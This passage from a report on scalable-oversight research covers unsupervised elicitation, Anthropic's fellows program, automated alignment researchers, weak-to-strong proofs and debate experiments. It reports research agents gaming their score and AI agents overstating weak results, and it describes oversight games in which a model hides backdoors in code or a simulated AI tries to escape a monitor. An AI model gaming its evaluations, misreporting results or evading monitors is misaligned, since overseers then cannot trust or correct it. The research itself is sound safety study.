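Wen and colleagues then tried ICM on data Anthropic had used to train a commercial assistant, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took almost 400,000 pairs of answers from this dataset and removed the human preference labels. ICM labeled 6,000 pairs, a first reward model trained on those labeled the rest, and the researchers trained a final reward model on the full set. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, was 75.0 percent, compared with 72.2 percent for a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels.

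The researchers used each reward model to train an assistant from the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The assistant trained without human labels won 60 percent of comparisons with the other one. These comparisons relied on the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not on human judges. Both assistants were far behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training and won 92 percent of its comparisons with the assistant trained on human labels.

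An appendix describes a less favorable result with a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 pairs of answers, human labels produced a better reward model than ICM on average. The difference was clearest on two hard parts of RewardBench, one in mathematics, where most of the reward models scored close to chance but the one trained on human labels reached 66 percent. ICM beat human labels when it had 5,000 unlabeled pairs and the human-supervised model had only 512 labeled ones, a realistic comparison if expert labels are scarce.

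Wen and colleagues expect unsupervised methods to outperform human labels once models surpass people at most relevant tasks. That may happen, but the Claude 4 Sonnet result shows that human labels don't necessarily become less useful as models become more capable. Unsupervised methods bring out what a model already knows, so they can't teach it anything new.

ICM also fails when the desired answer depends on something the model does not associate with the task. The researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a Llama model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model does not normally judge poems by whether they mention the sun. For the same reason, Wen, Ankner and colleagues wrote in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's research blog, that people would still have to describe the task or write the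 principles a model should follow. Someone also has to check that the model has interpreted these as intended, and the paper suggests using scalable oversight for this.

Long texts are another difficulty, because the basic method must fit many labeled examples into the model's input at once. For the commercial data, the researchers used a variant that fine-tunes models on batches of labels instead. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later built datasets around three realistic difficulties for methods of this kind. No technique they tested, including new ones they designed, reliably did well on these datasets. The authors came from MATS, Anthropic and its fellows program.

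### Who supplied what

Unlike the UCL debate paper, neither of Wen's papers names a funder or states who did what. The affiliations and the materials are the main evidence of what each side contributed.

| | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Authors listing Anthropic | Khan, Perez, Bowman | Wen, Ankner, Somani, Marks, Goldman-Wetzler, Burns, Perez, Leike |
| Authors listing a university | Wen and Huang (Tsinghua); Zhong and Steinhardt (Berkeley); Bowman and He (NYU); Feng (NYU and George Washington) | He (NYU); Feng (George Washington) |
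| Other authors | None | Hase (Schmidt Sciences); Petrini (independent); Sleight (Constellation) |
| Models trained | Llama 2, DeepSeek-Coder | Llama 3.1, several Claude models |

The 2024 paper needed little that only a company could provide. NYU researchers had created QuALITY and the debates that the model first imitated, and the training software was public. Anthropic's most likely contribution was supervision. According to MATS's *Jiaxin Wen* page, Khan and Perez, along with Buck Shlegeris, mentored Wen in the summer 2024 program, and one of Wen's topics was deception that emerges from RLHF.

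For the 2025 paper, Anthropic must have supplied the pretrained Claude models, the commercial preference data and the reward model that compared the assistants. The university authors' contribution is harder to identify. He He and Shi Feng had already worked with Wen on the 2024 paper and may have helped with the design or the writing, but the paper doesn't link either of them to a particular experiment. Outsiders can't repeat the Claude experiments, but they can repeat the Llama ones, since the code is public and ICM needs only two to four passes through the model per label.

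### What an author list leaves out

Wen listed only Tsinghua on the September 2024 paper, but Wen's CV shows an internship with the NYU Alignment Research Group from April 2024, a place at MATS from June and a contract with Anthropic from August. Going by listed affiliations, Wen would count as a university author on the first paper and a company author on the second, although Wen was already working for Anthropic when the first came out. Neither paper lists MATS as an affiliation. Bowman listed both NYU and Anthropic on the September 2024 paper but only Anthropic on the UCL debate paper earlier that year.

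The author lists show lasting ties between the researchers. Wen, Perez, He and Feng co-authored both papers, and the second paper's acknowledgments thank Khan and Zhong, who co-authored the first. Readers can also use the lists to see who is responsible for the work. Chandna and colleagues took their concerns to Wen before publishing them, and the authors replied, clarifying which flaws were intentional.

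Some co-authors on the 2025 paper may not have had access to Anthropic's pretrained models or preference data. An NYU professor, for example, could have co-written the paper after seeing only summary results. The paper doesn't identify the co-author who repeated the experiment on Claude, but that person must have had access to a model that the public could not use.

The names also don't show who chose the questions. Wen was already interested in helping people supervise stronger models, and had written a paper with Zhong and Huang on breaking programming problems into parts that people could check. The idea for the 2024 study could have come from Wen, NYU or the mentors at MATS. Knowing who proposed it would help show whether joint work lets outsiders pursue their own questions or mainly gives a company more staff to work on its agenda.

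The papers also don't state who could have stopped their release. Anthropic could have prevented the Claude experiments by refusing access to its models and data. It may also have had a right to review the results, and Wen's contract may have included terms about publication, but the papers mention neither. Both papers came out with code, so any such right did not prevent their publication. A joint paper that a company blocked would have no public author list to count.

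## The Anthropic Fellows Program and weak-to-strong supervision

Jiaxin Wen came to Anthropic through an NYU internship and MATS. The company also runs the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays outsiders to do safety research with its staff for a few months. In two projects connected with the program, published in April and August 2026, AI agents did much of the research. The agents beat people at tasks with a clear score, mostly using open-weight models. The researchers also tried the approach on Claude models, which nobody outside Anthropic could have done.

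### A four-month place

Anthropic announced the program in 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. In the previous year, its researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, including the UCL debate paper. The company had also found that supporting newcomers sped up its own safety work. The pilot was mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety. Fellows would work full-time for six months without becoming employees, and Anthropic wanted each to produce a paper as first or joint first author.

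According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part in the program since early 2025. A fellowship now lasts four months. Each fellow gets a weekly stipend of $3,850 and about $15,000 a month for computing, so a fellowship costs roughly $125,000 in all. Applicants don't need a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning, but they need permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows.

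Anthropic's mentors pitch projects that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows choose one and develop it with the mentor. Some projects also have a mentor from outside Anthropic. Owain Evans, for example, helped supervise a study of how one model can pass a preference to another through apparently unrelated data.

Fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces, and aim to produce something public, usually a paper, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that all fellows' projects use open-weight models. OpenAI (2026) set similar terms for a fellowship that began in September, offering API credits but no access to its internal systems. Under these rules, a company doesn't have to open its systems to short-term visitors, and other researchers can usually repeat what a fellow did. But a fellow who finds a promising method can't learn whether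 it works on the company's best models unless an employee tries it.

Over 65 percent of fellows have published work from their fellowship. In an earlier advertisement for the mid-2026 cohorts, Anthropic said that over 80 percent of previous fellows had produced papers. This may not be a real decline, since the earlier figure may count unpublished papers and the newer one may include fellows who are still writing. Anthropic doesn't explain why the rest have not published. Some projects fail and others take longer than four months, so the figure doesn't show whether the company has ever held a paper back.

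### Hiring the fellows

More than 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts have joined Anthropic full-time. According to the earlier advertisement, over 40 percent had received an offer. Some may have declined, though the figures cover different cohorts. Anthropic clearly runs the program partly to recruit, and the advertisement listed interest in working there full-time as one sign of a good fit.

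The program seems to extend outside research rather than absorb it. It has brought in physicists, mathematicians and security specialists, many of whom might never have worked on AI safety otherwise. Most fellows have not joined Anthropic, and the company says it has helped many of them find safety work at other organizations. The work they published as fellows remains public. The program also produced Petri, a tool anyone can use to test a model's behavior in simulated conversations.

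The worry about absorption concerns fellows who join Anthropic afterward. Employees can use the company's own models and data, but other researchers may be unable to repeat their results, and the company decides what to release. Universities also lose people who might have supervised students, and can't easily compete on pay because the fellows' stipend is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, several times what most doctoral students receive.

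A four-month limit also favors shorter projects. A fellow would need an extension for a project like NYU's 2023 debate study, which took nearly a year.

Anthropic's figures can't settle the matter because they don't show what fellows would have done without the program. Its effect on the number of independent researchers depends on where Anthropic's hires would otherwise have worked. Hiring a doctoral student may take someone away from university research, but hiring an engineer from a software company does not. The program probably increases the amount of published safety research in the short run.

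Researchers also move from companies to universities. Wen listed Anthropic as an affiliation on the 2025 paper about training without human labels, but UC Berkeley on the August 2026 follow-up. The follow-up's lead author, Chen Yueh-Han, gave an NYU email address and listed both the fellowship and Anthropic as affiliations. Chen and Wen had already written a paper with He He of NYU and Shi Feng about predicting which AI research ideas would work.

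### Nine agents and two Qwen models

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in April 2026, describes an attempt to automate research on weak-to-strong supervision. The researchers did the work partly within the fellowship. They chose this problem because success is measured by a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR), so an agent can try an idea, see the score and try again without a person judging each result.

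The teacher and student were both open-weight Qwen models from Alibaba. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters, and the student, a newer model, had 4 billion. They were small enough for each training run to take less than two hours, and the student was much more capable than the teacher. The researchers built three datasets, each with a separate set of test questions that were harder or came from a different source.

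| Dataset | What the model decides | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Which of two chatbot answers is better | Other published preference tests |
| Mathematics | Whether a solution is correct | Problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition |
| Code | Whether a program is correct | Harder programming problems |

For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods on the chat data. One method trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and another uses only those the teacher is confident about. A third draws on the student's own untrained judgments, and the fourth trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best result was a PGR of 0.23.

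Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. Each had its own workspace, the code for the methods the researchers had tried, and a forum for sharing results with the others. Each copy could train models as it liked, but it didn't have the correct labels. To test an idea, it sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned a score.

After five days, or 800 hours of work across the nine agents, the best PGR was 0.97, meaning the student had nearly matched a copy of itself trained on correct labels. The run cost about $18,000 in computing and API fees, slightly more than a fellow's computing budget for one month.

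The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking at the model's internal activity or changing how much weight each training example receives. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers. The agents did worse with detailed instructions, because an agent that had to plan, write code and run a full experiment in a fixed order could not stop to run a quick test of whether its idea made sense.

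The agents had advantages over the people they were compared with. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. The people were also adjusting known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they wanted, so some of their final score came from keeping attempts that happened to do well on those particular test questions.

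A better test is to try a method on data the agents had not used in their search. The researchers applied the best method to the other two datasets, changing only its settings. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best result from the published methods was about half as high. Another of the agents' methods reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained judgments, which were much poorer for programs than for mathematics.

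The agents sometimes gamed the score instead of solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

### How one of the agents' methods works

One method, EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. It estimates how far to trust each of the teacher's labels and corrects the doubtful ones before the student learns from them.

1. Before any training, the student compares the two answers in each pair several times, with different wordings of the question and with the answers in both orders. Three wordings and two orders give six readings, which together show which answer it leans toward and how strongly.
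2. The program records how confident the teacher was, how much the six readings varied and whether they agreed with the teacher's label.
3. It uses this information to estimate how often the teacher is wrong about pairs of each kind. It has no correct answers to check against, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave, taking the student's leanings into account.
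4. It combines the student's leaning with the teacher's label to get a new probability for each answer.
5. The student trains on these probabilities. The program then uses the trained student's predictions to improve its estimate of the teacher's errors, updates the probabilities and trains the student again.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. If the teacher has chosen B, the probability that A is really better is

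P(A | teacher chose B) = P(A) × P(teacher chooses B | A) / [P(A) × P(teacher chooses B | A) + P(B) × P(teacher chooses B | B)]

Suppose the student's readings give a 70 percent probability that A is better, but the teacher chose B. For pairs like this one, the teacher chooses B 80 percent of the time when B is better and 40 percent of the time when A is better. The formula then gives A a probability of about 54 percent, so the new label slightly favors A despite the teacher's choice. If the teacher were only guessing on such pairs, A would stay at 70 percent.

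The method depends on the student already assigning a fairly high probability to the correct answer. If the starting probability of A is 52 percent instead of 70, the same calculation gives A only 35 percent, and the teacher's label does not change. The student then learns the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the model's initial leanings on this data were too weak to correct many labels.

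They suspected they had failed to draw out the model's knowledge. They had asked only for an immediate choice between A and B, and a model that can reason before choosing might have clearer preferences. They also raised the more general problem that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on. The result on code fits this explanation too.

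Accounts of the trial differ on which method it tested. Anthropic described the method as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's news article *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* said the winning method's effect had vanished in production. The full report identifies the method as EM Posterior, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the record of 0.97. The researchers tried only one idea on Claude, so the trial is weak evidence about the agents' other methods, including the best one.

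No outside group could have run the trial. Customers could pay to use Claude Sonnet 4, but the trial required Anthropic's comparison data, the system that trains its commercial models, and a version of Sonnet 4 from before its final training. Outsiders can repeat the main experiment with the published code and the two Qwen models. They can also try the methods on larger open-weight models, which might reveal similar problems, but they can't test them on Claude in the same way.

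The researchers reported this result in a single paragraph, which they could have left out without anyone outside Anthropic noticing. Readers would then have seen only the successes on small models and might have expected similar gains on Claude. They still have to take the result largely on trust, because the paragraph gives the gain but not the original score or the size of the noise.

### Ten unwanted behaviors

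The August follow-up, like an earlier fellows' project, aimed to make models behave better. In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) released the earlier project's agent, described in *A3*, which trains models to reduce problems such as political bias and agreeing too readily with users. The follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten such problems and used people as a comparison for seven of them.

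Other agents first surveyed the published research on each problem. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour. The agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests and rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

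On each test, the agents' score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covered:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 60 percent of the gap to a perfect score of 1.0. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is calculated the same way, but its ceiling may be far below a perfect score. The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 60 percent of the gap on two tests and 10 percent on a third scores 33 percent, compared with 43 percent under an ordinary average. A method that produces no improvement on one of the tests scores zero overall.

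| Problem | Behavior | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flawed measure of the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answering harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
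| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For every problem, the highest-scoring method also helped on another test that the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also used Petri to run simulated conversations and found improvements for almost all the problems, though they had not used Petri scores to choose the methods.

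The improvement under Petri varied widely. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 before training to 2.1 afterward, on a scale where 10 is worst. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, although the same method had closed 82 percent of the gap on the public tests. A method from the middle of the deception rankings did about as well under Petri as the top-ranked method. Past a certain point, raising scores on the public tests may not have made the model more honest.

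### Twenty-eight researchers who could not test their ideas

For the human comparison, Chen and colleagues hired 28 people through Surge AI, the company that had supplied participants for the 2022 sandwiching study. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper about at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea and received $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, and the research team implemented and scored them.

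The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents could test about 150 methods for each problem and learn from every score, while the people could not test anything. The scoring rule especially penalizes untested ideas, because an idea that fails to improve results on even one test gets a total score of zero. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability.

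Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages all six ideas people submitted. Anthropic also gives a fairer comparison, in which the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues, who do not treat the experiment as a direct contest, suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

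The agents got similar results whether or not they started from a human idea. The researchers ran 30 searches that each began with one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All the agents had read the survey of published research, however, so even those that chose their own direction were building on other people's work.

### A test on an unreleased Claude

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data to improve a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65 percent of the gap on the ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

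The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. Tülu 3, a published recipe for training open-weight models, uses roughly 300,000 pairs of answers for a comparable stage. Anthropic also says the solution is about 15,000 times more efficient than its own alignment procedure, but outsiders can't check that without the company's internal figures.

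The comparison favors the agent in one respect, because the agent was trying to improve its score on Petri, which the researchers also used to compare the two models. Anthropic had trained the released model for many other purposes that this score doesn't measure. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which can change a model's behavior.

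As with Claude Sonnet 4, the experiment needed a model that only Anthropic had. The work took place during the fellowship and also involved an unreleased Claude, so it doesn't quite fit the company's April statement that fellows' projects use open-weight models. Chen's or Jan Hendrik Kirchner's affiliation with Anthropic may explain the access. An outside group can use the published code to try the same procedure on an open-weight model but can't check the figures of 65 and 72 percent.

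### Research that has no score

Neither study shows that agents can do research on questions whose answers nobody knows how to check. Chen and colleagues chose the ten problems because public tests for them already existed, and they contrast these with harder ones such as scalable oversight itself. If a problem is hard to check, an agent could produce a wrong answer that its supervisors accept. Even a great many experiments would not help if people could not tell which had succeeded.

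Weak-to-strong supervision is a special case because the Qwen experiment could be scored against hidden correct labels, which a real supervisor would not have. The agents solved this measurable version almost completely. Wen and colleagues hope that a general enough solution could later help train agents for research that is harder to score, but the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that they don't have such a solution yet.

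A study led by Princeton researchers gives some idea of how agents perform when they have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had done so well on the ten problems. The agent had six days, $3,000 in API credits and money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

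The agents did all the programming and ran their experiments without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterward. When AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents mostly added caveats. They left more than half of their API budget unspent.

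Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and might have preferred their own approaches. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions. The results date from August 2026, so newer models may do better. Still, they show that success at improving a known score did not carry over to deciding what evidence would answer a question.

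Another fellows' project looked at the choice of research questions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected experienced researchers' preferences on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, keeping pairs on which the researchers were confident and tended to agree. Claude Fable 5 matched their preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent agreement between people. These preferences are only opinions, and experienced researchers can be wrong about what will work. For example, Wen and colleagues found that their agents succeeded in many directions they had expected to fail.

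### What outsiders can still contribute

If agents can do the measurable part of the work for a few dollars an hour, outside researchers have less reason to spend months adjusting a training method to raise a known score. The same is true for fellows, because the agents did best on the kind of work that suits a four-month project with a clear measure of success. People still need to decide what to measure, and universities can do this without a company's models.

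In one experiment in the August study, Chen and colleagues let the agents see their score on only one test of prompt injection. The best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that test, but only 2 percent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. The agents needed several different tests of the same problem to find a method that worked more widely. University researchers wrote many of the tests in the study, including Tensor Trust, a collection of prompt injection attacks from an online game developed at UC Berkeley. Before agents can work on a new kind of misbehavior, someone has to notice it and write tests for it.

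Agents also rely on published research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used one technique from a 2023 paper, training a model on answers that don't simply agree with the user. In a version of the experiment without internet access, the agents' best method closed 29 percent of the gap when they had a survey of earlier research and 21 percent when they did not. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, companies that stopped publishing their methods would deprive other people's agents of material they could use.

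Outsiders can also run their own research agents. Both teams released their code, and the April experiment cost less than many university groups spend on equipment. Larger versions are harder to afford. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, they used 12 agents with eight high-end GPUs each for a week. Those 96 GPUs were about three times as many as the NYU group had advertised to recruits in 2023.

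## Oversight research that relied on published work alone

Most of the projects described so far included someone who worked for an AI company or held a fellowship there. Other researchers have built on published oversight work without a job or fellowship at the organization that produced it. University researchers have proved when a student model can outperform its teacher, and small outside groups have found some conditions under which debate helps a judge. These groups mostly queried existing models, so they could test whether debate improves a judge's verdicts, but not whether training a large commercial model on those verdicts improves the model.

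### OpenAI's experiment and its grants

Burns and colleagues published their weak-to-strong experiment in December 2023, when all of them were at OpenAI. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. On 22 collections of language tasks, a model at roughly the level of GPT-2 labeled the examples used to train GPT-4. GPT-4 typically reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.5.

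Adding a term to the training objective raised this to nearly 0.8. The term rewards the student for confident answers, even when they differ from the teacher's, which reduces the pressure to copy the teacher's mistakes. The results were much worse on ChatGPT data, where the student had to predict which answers people would prefer. The confidence term did not solve this, and no method worked consistently across settings.

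Burns and colleagues also warned that their setup might make the problem look easier than it is. A large model has read a lot of human writing, so it may imitate human mistakes more readily than the mistakes of a small model. Its training text also includes examples of people doing these tasks well, but may include no direct examples of superhuman performance.

The design doesn't require expensive models or human participants, and OpenAI released code for it. Anyone with two models of different ability can use it, as Wen and colleagues did in 2026 when they had Claude agents study two small Qwen models. The ChatGPT part was the closest to how companies train their products, but outsiders could not repeat it because the data were internal.

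Alongside the paper, OpenAI announced a $10 million grant program with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, for research on aligning superhuman AI. The program, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment.

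A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the grant money came from Schmidt Futures, which had also supported NYU's debate work. OpenAI did not give each funder's share in its announcement. A grant leaves researchers freer than a job does, but OpenAI still listed the topics that interested it most, including weak-to-strong training and scalable oversight.

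### When a student can beat its teacher

The OpenAI experiments showed that students often beat their teachers, but did not prove why. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a proof for tasks in which a model predicts a number and its error is the average squared distance from the truth:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared distance between the trained student's predictions and the teacher's labels. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least this amount.

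Suppose there are only two examples, so that a pair of predictions is a point on a graph. The truth is (0, 0) and the teacher's labels are (3, 4). The student can produce only points on the horizontal axis, so the closest it can get to the teacher is (3, 0). It therefore copies the teacher's error on the first example but not on the second. Its total squared error is 9, compared with 25 for the teacher, and the difference, 16, is the squared distance between student and teacher.

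The guarantee is useful because researchers can measure misfit without knowing the correct answers. But it assumes that the student can represent the truth and that training finds the closest possible fit to the teacher's labels. The functions the student can learn must also form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. If the student can copy its teacher perfectly, the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no improvement. A large language model may well be able to copy most of a small model's mistakes.

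*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification tasks, such as marking an answer right or wrong. Mulgund and Pabbaraju, who listed University of Illinois Chicago and Stanford addresses, noted that the set of functions may not be convex in most practical cases. They proved a similar result for weighted combinations of several strong models, with an extra error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

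Other proofs deal with how long to train the student. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), at the South Korean university KAIST, studied small neural networks in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. With plenty of data, the student corrected some of the teacher's labels early on, but further training could make the student worse. This fits OpenAI's observation that stopping training at the best moment sometimes helped, although finding that moment usually requires correct answers.

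In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) of McGill University studied networks whose strength depends only on their width. In the best case, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. They also identified conditions under which the student gains less or nothing.

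Most of these proofs give the student some advantage, such as greater capacity or an early stop. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher could still outperform it. In its linear regression setting, whether the student keeps more of the teacher's useful signal than of its noise depends on how many examples the teacher labels. All these models are far simpler than GPT-4. The proofs describe ways a student could improve on its teacher, but they can't predict whether a particular language model will.

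### NYU's baseline at Google DeepMind

Companies also used published designs from universities. Kenton and colleagues took the consultancy comparison in their 2024 debate experiments from NYU and adapted prompts from Khan and colleagues' UCL paper. All 11 authors listed Google DeepMind as their only affiliation. Some could still have held university posts without listing them, as Bowman did when he left NYU off the UCL paper.

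The study used 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about five million calls to models. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides of each debate, and four models served as judges. On text tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate's advantage over an unaided judge depended on the judge's ability. Debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate, but it made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate. It also made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when that model judged copies of itself.

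Kenton and colleagues also tried a fairer kind of consultancy, proposed by Fabien Roger, in which the consultant argues for the answer it thinks is right. Judges found consultants equally convincing whether their answers were right or wrong. In the matching form of debate, where an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges caught many more wrong answers but accepted slightly fewer right ones.

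These effects can cancel out in the overall score. Suppose the model chooses the right answer 84 times out of 100. A judge who accepts 95 percent of the right answers and rejects 20 percent of the wrong ones will be correct about 83 times. A judge who accepts 88 percent of the right answers and rejects 55 percent of the wrong ones will also be correct about 83 times. But training on the first judge's verdicts would reward about 13 wrong answers, compared with about 7 for the second, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a judge's usefulness for training.

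The researchers also read 12 debates on a logic task that the strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's case.

Consultancy, the baseline in NYU's debate experiments, also describes how most people use AI. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is already in a consultancy.

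### Four oversight games at MIT

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues at MIT estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and model grows. They set up four games in which the model tries to defeat the overseer. One was debate, modeled on Kenton and colleagues' setup, with the judge as overseer. In Mafia, a party game, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, a simulated AI tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it.

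The researchers calculated each model's Elo rating in each role and compared it with the model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than inspectors did, mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked at all.

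With a gap of 400 points in general ability, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates for an overseer facing such a gap:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who flips a coin is right half the time, so the 51.7 percent suggests that debate gives almost no help at this gap, even though it appears far ahead. The estimates are also extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377 and no pair was more than 274 points apart. Each debate dataset had only 20 questions.

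These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance is a product:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose an overseer has an 800-point advantage in the game against a model of equal general ability, and that this advantage shrinks by one point for every point by which the model is more capable than the overseer. Against a model 800 points more capable, the overseer has no advantage and wins half the time. If the overseer instead oversees an intermediate model 400 points more capable than itself, and that model oversees the strongest one, the overseer in each stage has a 400-point advantage. Each stage then succeeds 91 percent of the time, and both succeed 83 percent of the time. This assumes that a model that has passed one stage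 can be trusted in the next, and that an error in one stage doesn't make errors in later stages more likely.

Engels and colleagues could query commercial models but could not retrain many of them, so they used prompts to make models play the adversary. They thought models trained to be adversarial would provide a more realistic test. The US National Science Foundation supported the work.

### A critic for code and logic

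In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal returned to the case in which the judge can see everything. Elasky and Nakasako work at Palaestra Research, and Goyal is independent. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test because a program can check the answers to both.

A proposer model answers a problem and defends its answer. A critic, which is a copy of the same model, states whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The consultancy condition has no critic. No model has to defend an answer it considers wrong, which avoids the reluctance to lie that had undermined NYU's code debates.

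Elasky and colleagues measured the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. For the verdict "incorrect", precision is the share of rejected answers that really were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". If 70 of 100 answers are right and the judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 70 percent but its macro-F1 is only about 41 percent.

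| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy | Judge checked the work: consultancy | Judge checked the work: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B and gpt-oss 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
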